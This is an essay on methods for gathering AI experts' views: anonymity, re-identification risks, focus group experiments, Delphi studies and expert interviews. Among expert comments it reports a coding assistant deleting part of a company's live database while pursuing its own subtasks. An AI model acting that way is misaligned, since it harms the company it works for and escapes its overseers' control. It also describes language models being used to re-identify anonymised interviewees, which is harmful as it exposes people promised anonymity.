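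Chatham House holds some meetings off the record when its Rule is not strict enough, but then nobody may publish the information, which would defeat the purpose of a study. A focus group needs an arrangement in between, in which the researchers may publish unattributed statements and the participants agree to keep the whole discussion to themselves.

Organisers should quote the rule they mean and not just its name, because its wording varies. The version in ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule*, a page from an Estonian defence think tank, includes a second condition, that nobody may disclose that the information came from that meeting. The Budapest paper gives the date and time of the call, which would have broken this version but not the current one.

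The Chatham House Rule is hard to enforce outside Chatham House. The institute can expel members who break the Rule and refuse to invite guests back, but it takes no responsibility for breaches at other organisations' meetings. University researchers have no comparable sanction against a senior official who breaks it. They can ask participants to sign a promise of confidentiality, and most will probably keep it, but the risk that someone won't grows with the size of the group. If each of the seven other participants independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling an outsider that a particular expert was there, the chance that at least one will do so is about 30 per cent.

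### How a few details identify someone

Even if nobody reveals who took part, a report can identify an expert through a combination of details that seem harmless on their own. In a country with 400 AI specialists who meet a researcher's screening criteria, for example, a report could identify a group member by describing her as a 52-year-old woman with a doctorate in statistics who works for a ministry.

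| Detail added | Specialists who still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Woman | 100 |
| Works for a ministry | 12 |
| Has a doctorate in statistics | 3 |
| Is 52 years old | 1 |

Now suppose the report says only that she works in the public sector, is between 40 and 59 and has a postgraduate degree. If 80 of the 400 work in the public sector, 45 of those 80 are in that age range and 30 of those 45 have a postgraduate degree, she could be any of 30 people. The broader description still tells readers that she is an experienced, highly educated public employee, which is most of what they need to judge her remarks.

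An expert's own words can identify her even if the report withholds her name. If she says that her ministry's software wrongly rejected half of last year's subsidy claims from beekeepers, everyone who worked on those claims will know who is speaking. The researcher could write instead that software in a public office rejected many valid applications. This keeps the lesson about AI but removes the details that identify her. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes software that applies the same principle to interviews. The software works out the main topic, keeps the details that matter to it, and makes the others more general.

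If someone learns who attended, they need to distinguish only eight people instead of 400. Anyone who stands out in the group, such as the only lawyer or the oldest member, then has very little protection. Each broad category should therefore cover several people in the room as well as many people in the country.

Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár listed their group's ages, degrees and employers separately rather than participant by participant, which hides most of the combinations that make identification easy. They could have hidden more by giving a broad age range instead of the exact lowest and highest ages, and "public sector" instead of the types of state workplace. Writing in Hungarian also helped a little, because its pronouns don't show a speaker's gender. An English translator has to avoid "he" and "she" to preserve that protection in a group with only one woman.

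A description is less likely to identify an expert if it fits many people. Field and colleagues list each participant by number, with a type of employer and a role. Seven of the 25 are all listed as research scientists at a "frontier AI company", which the study defines as one of five large developers. Those companies employ so many researchers that the entry reveals little about who the participant is. A description such as "a computer scientist at a Hungarian ministry" sounds just as vague, but it reveals more because it fits far fewer people.

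If every quotation carries its speaker's number, readers can check whether Participant 7 contradicts an earlier statement, but they can also combine Participant 7's quotations to work out who the speaker is. Leaving out the numbers makes identification harder but prevents readers from checking for contradictions. In a group of eight from a small country, it is usually safer to leave the numbers out and say in the text when two important remarks came from the same person.

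### When software does the searching

Language models that can search the web have made it much easier to identify an unnamed expert, which until recently took patience and knowledge of the field. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the scientists' interviews mentioned specific published work, and that widely available models could link six of these to particular publications. Some of those six interviews could be traced to a specific person.

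*AgentDoxx* (2026) describes a later test on all 1,250 interviews. In a first pass, the software produced candidates it rated highly likely for about a tenth of the interviews. These results had not yet been verified, so they don't show that a tenth of the interviewees were identified. But a confident wrong answer can also do harm if it leads an employer to blame the wrong person.

Li told Anthropic about the problem and suggested hiding the data, at least temporarily, and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li objects that participants may still have expected anonymity, since the interviewer had told one of the groups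 that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Anthropic's position is defensible on consent, but few people given that reassurance would guess that a stranger might be able to work out their names.

Experts are particularly easy to identify because their work leaves a public trail, and screening criteria that require publications and conference talks guarantee that every participant has one. Li points out that the risk grows after a study is published, because participants publish more and search tools improve. Anonymity promised in 2022 therefore has to hold against software that did not exist then. The Budapest researchers published short quotations instead of full transcripts, which leaves such software much less text to analyze.

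### What readers can no longer check

Anonymity protects experts but also withholds information that readers could use to judge them. In 2026, for example, the organisers of a private meeting for leaders in AI safety published their guests' survey answers without names. One reader commented online that they put little credence in anonymous AI safety "experts" and could find no other mention of that year's meeting. Another replied that an established organisation ran it as a small event for leaders in the field.

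The reply gives readers a reason to believe that the respondents were carefully selected, but readers must still trust the organisers' idea of a leader, which other commenters questioned. One thought the organisers had favoured people with a particular outlook. Another suggested checking whether the strongest critics from each camp had been invited, which outsiders can't do without a guest list.

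The objection to anonymity is stronger for some statements than others. Readers can examine an unnamed expert's reasoning when she explains why a safety test might miss a dangerous ability. But if she says only that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, they need to know who she is and how good her earlier estimates were. Anonymity therefore does less damage to a focus group than to a survey that reports numbers, provided the focus group's report includes the experts' reasons.

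Readers also can't tell what interests an unnamed expert has. The Budapest group found it acceptable, under certain conditions, for military AI to break Asimov's laws. Readers would benefit from knowing whether the people who said this worked in defence, but labelling each quotation could expose them. The researchers could have reported a count instead, for example that three people defended the exception and two of them worked in defence or security.

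Another possible solution is for a small panel of trusted people from different organisations to check anonymous writers' credentials, funding and biases. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* proposes this in response to anonymous critiques of AI safety organisations, though it accepts that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects. Such a panel could also have checked the Budapest participants, whose credentials readers know only from the researchers who invited them. But each additional person who knows the names could reveal them.

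A third possibility is to publish a list of participants without linking anyone to an answer. GovAI's *New Survey*, which asked 51 experts what companies developing AGI should do to keep it safe, lists the 33 who agreed to be named. This works well for a survey of that size. In a group of eight, a published list would make it easy to work out who said what, and it would also break the Chatham House Rule.

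### Named experts at Elon University

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina regularly invites experts to write about the future of technology. Its *Being Human in 2035* reports on a canvassing from the winter of 2024 to 2025, in which 301 experts answered at least one question and 191 wrote about how AI might change people. The Center lists the names and positions of the experts who wrote the most detailed essays. Other experts chose to remain anonymous and could describe their background for readers instead.

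The Center states that all remarks reflect personal positions, not those of employers. This disclaimer suits many people, including a Google vice president on the list. It would not have helped those in Budapest whose workplaces allowed them to express only the institution's opinion.

Names let readers follow a person over time. Carol Chetkovich, a retired professor of public policy, contributed to the 2025 report and also appears in the previous one, Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024), which quotes her question, "At what point might humans become obsolete?" A reader can compare her two contributions and, in 2035, check the later one against what has happened. Only the researchers could do the same for the Budapest study's participants, by keeping a secure list of who said what and publishing the results in 2032 without names.

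The Center invited more than 2,000 people it had identified as experts, but encouraged them to forward the link to others. If someone who came through a forwarded link chose to remain anonymous, readers may have only that person's own description of their expertise to rely on. The Budapest criteria were stricter in this respect, since the researchers knew whom they had invited.

### Does anonymity make experts more candid?

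The main argument for anonymity is that it lets experts speak more freely. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in discussions like these. Chatham House calls its Rule an aid to free discussion, but that description states the Rule's purpose and doesn't measure its effect.

The Budapest account gives only a hint that anonymity made the experts more candid. According to its conclusions, they thought Hungary was already behind in making and carrying out concrete plans for AI, although the government had a national AI strategy. They also expected that those who gained power through AI would not have people's development in mind, even if media under their control claimed otherwise. A state employee might well have been reluctant to say either under their own name. But both remarks are general, and nobody knows what the same people would have said on the record.

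To test properly whether anonymity makes experts more candid, researchers would randomly assign willing experts to groups, tell half the groups that the report would name them and the other half that it would not, and ask every group the same questions. Independent readers could then count criticisms of employers and admissions of doubt without knowing which groups had been anonymous. More criticism would not necessarily mean more honesty, since people who don't have to answer for their words can also exaggerate.

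Such a test would still miss the experts who refuse to take part under their own names, and their absence may matter more than any change in what the others say. In the GovAI survey, 18 of the 51 respondents are missing from the public list, even though it doesn't show how anyone answered. Some may simply have ignored the request. In Budapest, requiring names would probably have kept out the state employees, who knew most about how the government used AI. Anonymity doesn't guarantee a good turnout either. Field and colleagues offered it to everyone, but 157 of the 182 researchers they invited did not take part.

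## Experiments on online groups and group discussion

None of the main experiments on focus groups and group discussion involved senior AI experts. Most participants were students or other members of the public, who discussed health, politics or a football coach, or estimated figures from an almanac. Findings about how people behave in conversation, such as their reluctance to contradict the rest of the group, probably apply to specialists at least in part. Findings about how much people have to say are harder to apply to specialists, who know more about their subject and often disagree about it in more detail.

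### In person, on video or in writing

Guest, Namey, O'Regan and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online*, compared four formats for focus groups and individual interviews with 171 women in North Carolina. The women had recently been pregnant and hoped to be again, and most were white, well educated and in their early thirties. They discussed medical risks in pregnancy, including the Zika virus. Some met the interviewer in person, some by video and some in a live text chat. The rest wrote over several days, groups on a message board and individuals by email. Each format had six focus groups and twelve interviews, and the same interviewer asked everyone the same questions.

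The assignment was only partly random. The first 15 women to enrol went to the in-person format, the next 15 to video, and so on in rotation. A computer then picked two women from each batch for interviews and left the other 13 available for a focus group. This is less rigorous than full randomization, but the women could not choose their own format. If they could have, the message board might have attracted people who like writing.

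Two analysts independently labelled the topics in every transcript, then settled their differences to produce a list of 85 topics. The table shows what they found in the focus groups.

| Format | Themes found, out of 85 | Groups in which someone disclosed something sensitive | Groups with disagreement about abortion | Participants who gave no opinion on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 80 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0% |
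| Video | 75 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 18% |
| Live chat | 79 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 12% |
| Message board | 77 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 21% |

People produced far more words when they spoke than when they typed, but the format made little difference to which themes came up. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that a count of themes can't measure depth. This limitation matters for expert groups, because an engineer's detailed account of why a safety test failed is much more useful than the fact that she mentioned testing.

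The format also had no clear effect on disclosures of sensitive behavior, such as drinking or smoking during pregnancy. It may still affect how frank AI experts are, since they could lose their jobs over what they say.

The largest difference was in disagreement. When the interviewer asked whether Zika had affected the women's views on abortion, someone contradicted an earlier speaker in ten of the twelve text groups, but in only four of the twelve groups whose members could see each other. If the format made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance between 1 and 4 per cent of the time, depending on which of the study's two published figures is used. Guest and colleagues advise caution because they tested many outcomes. The analysis also covers only one question, and a group whose members happened to agree would have shown no disagreement in any format.

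Still, the result is relevant to focus groups with experts who are reluctant to contradict a colleague. Written groups may draw out more disagreement, but they also make it easier to say nothing, as about a fifth of the message-board participants did on this question.

Participants liked the video groups least. Almost a quarter said the format had made them less willing to share, and one said that "seeing the other participants made me more nervous to be open". Connections froze, and participants couldn't chat beforehand because the sound came on only when everyone was ready to start. The study took place in 2016 and 2017, before the pandemic made video calls routine, so senior professionals would probably feel more at ease today. A moderator can allow time for small talk by opening the call ten minutes early.

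A video group also cost $732 more than an in-person group if nobody had to travel. When Guest and colleagues added the estimated cost of a four-hour round trip for the researchers, meeting in person became the most expensive option. They had paid for a commercial video platform, so a university that already has a Zoom licence would spend much less on video.

### How much a single group misses

In *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017) analysed 40 focus groups with African American men in Durham, North Carolina, about how the men seek health care. They noted the group in which each theme first appeared, then calculated how many groups they would have needed to find 80 or 90 per cent of all the themes. An unusually talkative first group could have distorted the count, so they also shuffled the order of the groups and repeated the calculation.

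Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019) found in *What Influences Saturation?* that the first focus group produced 64 per cent of the themes. Three groups produced 84 per cent and six 90 per cent. Three were also enough to find the most common themes.

If there had been 100 themes, a researcher who held one group would have missed 36. Two more groups would have recovered 20 of these, and another three only six more. Later groups add less because the remaining themes are rare. If a theme comes up in one group out of five, a single group has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, three groups have a 51 per cent chance and six groups 26 per cent. One group is therefore good at finding common themes, but in a study of AI risk the researcher may most need to hear a rare one.

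In their own study, Hennink and colleagues analysed ten groups of South Asian adults in Atlanta, who discussed diabetes, diet and exercise. The first group, made up of young men, produced 30 of the 50 themes. Of the 20 it missed, 15 were less common, but the other five came up in more than seven of the ten groups. Nearly all the themes from the first group were concrete, like the taste of healthy food. Themes about attitudes and feelings, like denial of illness, mostly came up in later groups.

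The moderator and the analysts caused some of the gaps. According to slides about the study from UC San Diego, the first group missed some themes because the moderator had not pursued the relevant questions. The analysts did not create a theme for cultural expectations until the third group, although people had mentioned the subject in both earlier ones. A researcher with only one transcript may likewise dismiss an important remark as an aside because nobody else has repeated it.

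Different kinds of people also added different things to the same theme. On the obstacles to exercise, the young men said education came first, the older men mentioned the weather, and the young women needed someone to accompany them to classes. The researchers needed at least five groups to fully understand most of the themes they traced in detail, and by the fifth group they had heard from younger and older people of both sexes.

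For a study of AI, the equivalent categories might be engineers, lawyers, officials and safety researchers. *Riddle me this*, a guide from FHI 360, the research organisation where Guest and Namey did this work, recommends three to six groups for each kind of participant. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) reviewed the literature in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* and suggest four groups for finding themes. The Budapest seniors held one session with a mix of professions. They probably raised more subjects than eight engineers would have, but a group with one military engineer can't show what military engineers disagree about.

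Focus group studies rarely rely on a single group. Carlsen and Glenton (2011), in *What about N?*, examined 220 such studies in health journals and found eleven that used only one. The researchers who ran those eleven didn't explain why, and 183 of the 220 papers gave no reason for their number of groups.

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to calculating how many interviews or groups a thematic analysis needs. One difficulty is that the number of themes depends on the analyst. Someone who records "job losses" as a single theme will reach saturation sooner than someone who separates factory jobs, office jobs and retraining. This is a good reason not to treat four groups as a fixed rule, especially for a subject as broad as the future of AI, but a second group still usually adds a good deal to the first.

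Even a complete list of themes would not show how common or correct the views are, because each view counts once, however many people hold it and whether or not it is right. The percentages also leave out anything that none of the groups thought of, so a danger that all 40 groups overlooked would not lower the first group's percentage.

### Agreeing with the majority

Conformity means changing one's answer to match other people's. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the replies matched the actors' answer.

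Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people they recruited on the University of Bern campus. The participants were 23 years old on average. Each sat in a row with five assistants posing as participants. All six called out their answers in order, and the real participant always went fifth. The assistants gave a wrong answer in six of the ten rounds.

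The researchers randomly chose half the participants to receive one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Those without this reward were wrong in 33 per cent of the six rounds, while those with it were wrong in 25 per cent. Nobody judged the lines alone, so some errors may have been honest mistakes, especially in the harder rounds.

The second part of the experiment avoids that problem and is closer to a focus group. Everyone answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, and the researchers randomly varied which answer the assistants gave. The share of real participants who favoured more power for trade unions was 72 per cent when the assistants favoured it and 29 per cent when the assistants opposed it. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

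Franzen and Mader note that the participants might rarely have thought about these questions. Specialists are probably harder to sway on topics they work on every day. An engineer who trains language models has her own opinion on whether they reason, but she may be as open to suggestion as a student when the discussion turns to pensions or war. Focus groups about the future of AI often cover topics outside the experts' own fields.

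Real groups also seldom contain five people who all agree against one. But the people in Bern were strangers, while experts often belong to the same professional circle. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian experiment in which political science students conformed more when the majority came from their own group. Recruiting mainly from one association or workshop could therefore increase the pressure to agree.

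The Bern experiment can't show whether people changed their opinions or only what they said. Mallinson and Hatemi tried to separate the two in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018). Their 58 participants, mostly undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University, considered whether the university had been right to fire its football coach, Joe Paterno, after the police arrested one of his former assistants for child sexual abuse. The students cared about this because Paterno was a symbol of the university.

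Each of the 34 students in the discussion condition stated an opinion, discussed it for 30 to 45 minutes with two to four actors who argued the opposite, and then voted by secret ballot. The other 24 students only read the same background information and a summary of the arguments. Thirty-eight per cent of the students in the discussions changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of the readers.

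The sample was small and included 16 pilot participants whom the researchers had not randomly assigned. Without them, the difference remained but was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

Mallinson and Hatemi also used video recordings to judge whether the students had changed their position aloud. A third changed it both aloud and in the secret ballot, 10 per cent only aloud, 10 per cent only in the ballot, and 47 per cent in neither. So most of those who gave in publicly had also changed their private answer.

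For a focus group, this means that a confidential questionnaire after the session can identify people who only pretended to agree, but not those who changed their minds during the discussion. Some of the students may have changed their minds for good reasons, since they heard arguments and could ask about them. But a researcher who wants eight independent opinions has to collect them before anyone speaks.

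### Polarisation, rank and unshared knowledge

Discussion can also cause group polarisation, in which people who start out leaning the same way end up leaning further that way. Suppose eight specialists privately put the chance that AI will reduce employment in their country at 60 per cent on average. They then spend an hour hearing mostly each other's reasons to expect job losses, and their average rises to 75 per cent. Conformity alone could have brought their individual answers closer to 60. To detect polarisation, a researcher needs everyone's answers from before and after the discussion, which the Budapest researchers do not report collecting.

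Deference to status can keep some opinions out of the discussion. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, note that people of lower rank may not voice their doubts in a meeting, and that dominant personalities can have too much influence. Olawade, Omeni and colleagues (2025), in their review *Enhancing qualitative research through virtual focus groups and artificial intelligence*, list power imbalances among the problems that remain when focus groups move online.

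Groups can also lose information when nobody feels under pressure. Suppose each of eight experts has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all eight know then has an 83 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 20 per cent for a fact that only one knows. The discussion therefore tends to cover what everyone already knew, though researchers invite specialists largely for what the others don't know. A moderator can make unshared facts more likely to come up by asking each expert what they have seen at work that the rest of the group probably hasn't.

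### Meetings, Delphi studies and markets

Graefe and Armstrong tested whether more structured methods lead to better answers. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most with four to six members. Each of four methods was used by eleven groups. All groups answered the same ten factual questions. In one, they had to estimate what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1 per cent in 1900. The students could earn money for accurate answers.

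| Method | What the students did | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | Talked and agreed on an answer | 7.21 |
| Nominal group | Wrote down estimates, discussed them, then wrote new ones | 5.92 |
| Delphi | Exchanged anonymous estimates and comments by computer, then revised their estimates | 5.62 |
| Prediction market | Used play money to trade contracts that paid according to the right answer | 7.07 |

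A group that answered 20 per cent when the correct figure was 13 had an error of seven percentage points. In the market, a student who thought the price was too low could buy, which raised the price. The last price counted as the group's answer.

Meetings had the largest average error, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. With eleven groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. On individual questions, Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings twice and never significantly less accurate. Markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Nominal groups were more accurate than meetings on one question and less accurate on another.

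Meetings did better in the experiment than specialists had expected. Eight researchers with experience of such methods had sent Graefe and Armstrong their predictions, and none expected meetings to outperform any of the alternatives. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) had called traditional meetings "inefficient and ineffective" for forecasts and decisions, but the experiment supports that verdict only weakly. Other studies also provide some evidence against meetings. Among those with numerical questions in one earlier review, three found Delphi more accurate than unstructured discussion, one found the reverse and two found no difference.

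Graefe and Armstrong also averaged the estimates that the students in each group had written before they interacted, and compared these averages with the final answers. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the simple average. So if a researcher wants a number from eight people with similar knowledge, emailing each of them and averaging their answers may work about as well as bringing them together to talk.

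The students enjoyed talking to each other more than working through a computer, and they rated nominal groups best overall. But students in ordinary meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers, while those in Delphi groups had the most, despite reporting the most disagreement. A pleasant, harmonious discussion is therefore poor evidence that the answers are good.

These results apply only loosely to AI experts. The students had no bosses among them, they all knew roughly the same things, and each question had a right answer in a reference book. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse when participants differ in rank and uncertainty is greater, but they did not test this. Specialists also have different knowledge to exchange, which could make discussion more valuable than it was for the students. For longer-range forecasts, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*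 describes a field experiment in which markets performed as well as Delphi, though this doesn't show how either would compare with a focus group.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to ask everyone to write down an answer before the discussion, but the evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. Nominal groups, which start this way, did not clearly outperform meetings in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment. Only one of the two earlier experiments they cite found an improvement.

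The better reason for written answers is that they record what people thought before they heard each other. The Budapest moderators could have asked each expert to send an estimate by private message before the discussion and another at the end, which would have shown whether anyone had changed their mind. Keeping the first answers private is best, because people may feel obliged to defend a position they have announced. Twenty-nine per cent of the Penn State students in the discussions said they had felt they had to stick to their position.

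Turn-taking gives quiet people a chance to speak, but it does not stop earlier speakers from influencing them. The participants in Bern answered in turn, and many still followed the four people they had just heard. Turn-taking works better if the experts first write something down and start from that. Moderators can also begin with a different person each time and leave the most senior until last. None of these experiments tested such rules separately, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense.

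The evidence for separating ranks is indirect too. Hennink and colleagues held separate groups for younger and older people and for men and women, and each kind of group added something. But they had no mixed groups for comparison, so they couldn't show that participants spoke more freely with people like themselves. Separation also has a drawback, because junior engineers lose the chance to question the head of a laboratory. Researchers could let the juniors meet first and have the moderator put their points to the senior group without names, though in a small field the seniors may still guess who made them.

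Holding several groups is the best-supported remedy, at least for finding more themes, but it is also the hardest to arrange, since four groups of eight would need 32 senior experts. A researcher who can find only eight could split them into two groups of four. In a session as long as the Budapest call, each person would have about 31 minutes instead of 16. If both groups raised the same danger unprompted, the researcher would know that it did not depend on one persuasive speaker. However, each group would contain less variety, and a single absence would leave only three people in a group. The moderator would also have to avoid carrying ideas from the first group into the second.

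Defenders of focus groups can reply that some of these remedies treat discussion as a source of error, when discussion is what the method is meant to record. This reply is strong when the researcher wants to know how experts argue. In that case, accuracy on almanac questions is not a fair test, because a focus group mainly collects reasons. Replacing the group with a Delphi study would also remove much of what the researcher wanted to observe.

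But the reply isn't an argument against private written answers or a second group, because both leave the conversation intact. They also make the conversation's effects easier to see. If eight experts agree at the end of an evening, a researcher without their earlier answers can't tell whether they always agreed or whether two of them persuaded the other six. Researchers also can't assume that experts change their minds as readily as students, since some AI experts have hardly changed their views even after months of structured debate.

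The reply also implies that researchers should report the objections and changes of mind that produced their themes. In North Carolina, all 85 themes appeared in the interviews as well as in the focus groups. The American medical library network NNLM (2016) summarises another study, by Namey and colleagues, in which individual interviews were consistently more cost-effective than focus groups. Researchers who publish only a list of themes could probably have obtained the same list from interviews for less money.

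## Interviews, Delphi panels and surveys of AI experts

Since the Budapest evening, researchers have asked AI specialists about many of the same dangers in interviews, surveys and Delphi studies. Most of these studies produced probabilities or percentages, which the Budapest group did not, and the largest described here had 34 times as many participants. These figures depend on who agreed to answer and how each person understood the question, even though they look more solid than the remarks of eight people. Researchers often need the experts' own words to find out how they understood the question.

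### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe a Delphi study that they ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. They recruited them through four channels:

- emails to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals;
- nominations by participants, who suggested colleagues;
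- a public form on which people could put themselves forward;
- approaches through professional networks.

They invited 826 people through the first two channels, and 163 of them completed the survey. If all 163 belong to the final panel, the other 109 panel members, or 40 per cent, came through the form or the networks. Someone who volunteers for a study of AI risk is probably more worried about it than the average specialist, a bias that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

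Delphi participants needed either two years' work in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI laboratories, government AI agencies and think tanks, and policy documents and widely read preprints counted as contributions. The Budapest researchers had required all four of experience, publications, talks and a membership. The hypothetical computer scientist in London who belonged to none of the Hungarian bodies would easily have qualified for the Delphi panel, but the bank engineer who builds fraud-detection software might not have, because banks are not among the listed employers.

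In practice, 228 of the 272 met both conditions. The panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company, so the panel had little first-hand knowledge of what happens inside those companies. The paper has 188 authors, many of them panel members, so readers can see who took part but not who gave which answer.

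The researchers asked experts about 24 risks from a catalogue that condenses 74 earlier lists. The risks range from discrimination, fraud and job losses to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 were eligible to rate environmental harm.

For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that might occur by autumn 2030. An expert might give 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 40 to substantial, 20 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is hard to quantify, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

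Everyone did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. The table shows the average chance for some of the risks they rated highest.

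| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power concentrated in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Companies or countries racing each other | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5 per cent.

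These probabilities can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because many of the risks overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong in both of the first two rows, and one event could cause several kinds of harm. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent, but the experts made no such estimate. The experts also disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Saeri and colleagues report that they differed most about the probability of catastrophe, so an average near 20 per cent may combine answers of 2 per cent and 60 per cent.

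In an interview for Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said the results show what experts think deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen. That reading is sensible, though it makes the ranking of the risks more useful than the percentages.

Even the ranking of risks depends on the question. When all 272 experts could pick up to three risks that most concerned them, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it came twentieth in the severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry more about risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale captures badly.

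### What moved between rounds

The first round collected ratings and optional written reasons. In October, the experts saw a summary written by a language model, followed by charts of everyone's answers and the anonymized reasons. They then revised their ratings. The researchers repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved overall, although readers could calculate this from the public data. To save time, they pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made it easiest to change nothing. So even if few ratings moved, that would be weak evidence that people had considered opposing views and rejected them.

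The published comments show some experts changing their minds. One raised the vulnerability of schools and universities to interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading others' comments on tutoring bots and grading software. Another decided that reckless competition could lead to quite severe disasters and raised several scores. Others kept their ratings. One, who thought every organisation was vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Another thought that calling regulators responsible for AI fraud was like calling judges responsible for crime. The researchers selected these comments to illustrate different lines of reasoning, so counting them would not show how many experts changed their minds.

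### What the comments revealed about the numbers

The written comments are most valuable for showing how experts interpreted "catastrophic". Several treated $20 billion a year as the threshold, apparently because that adds up to $100 billion over five years, whereas many readers will picture a single disaster. One expert wrote that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed that threshold. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for society overall.

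Both readings fit the scale. Under either, part of the probability in the table comes from ordinary losses that accumulate, some of which were already happening when the experts answered. The paper doesn't show how many experts counted this way. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, and the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap.

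The comments also prevented a misleading result. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the scale measured only harm to people, institutions and the environment. Some experts tried to rate suffering in machines, while others rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing that machines suffer. Because the comments revealed this confusion, Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that experts thought it unimportant.

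The comments on AI that pursues its own goals come close to a conversation. Some experts argued that AI has no real goals and only reflects human values. Another, replying to the summary of this view, described a coding assistant that deletes part of a company's live database while working through its own list of subtasks. This expert would call that a goal in conflict with a human one, whatever its origin. It is a good reply, because the company is harmed whether or not the AI has real goals. But a sceptic had to wait for the next round to answer, if there was one. In a focus group, the sceptic could have answered at once, and the moderator could have asked whether either of them would call a deleted database a loss of control.

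The panel had the advantage of size, since 125 people were eligible to rate this risk, far more than could take part in one conversation.

### Interviews with AI safety specialists

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 to collect opinions that people voice in casual conversation but seldom write down. The main questions were what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made.

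McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Many interviewees disliked this definition and talked about a different one, and McLean could notice and report the disagreement. In a survey, the same people might have answered a question based on McLean's definition without anyone learning that they rejected it.

Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. McLean warns that not every subject came up in every interview, so seven is a minimum, and the remaining eight were not necessarily undecided. These counts are still more informative than the Budapest paper's references to "our experts".

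The interviews are more useful for their arguments than for their counts. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some improvements, and four did not. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, remembered that many people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time, and suggested that they might now be making the same mistake about language models. Filan also asked what Google could do with an unlimited supply of new graduates, and thought it would soon run out of people to supervise them.

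Both arguments would start a discussion in a group, where someone would surely ask why the best graduates couldn't supervise the others. In an interview, only the interviewer can raise such an objection, and McLean wanted to collect views rather than test them. McLean also asked interviewees to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. This approach is nearly the opposite of a Delphi study, and it produces 17 separate opinions.

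McLean chose interviewees who were senior, easy to reach and varied in opinion and background. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. None came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early organisation in the field, because none of the staff McLean approached was available. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, and the interviews included no reply from its staff. A focus group with the same participants would have had the same gap, and might have made it worse by letting the critics encourage each other.

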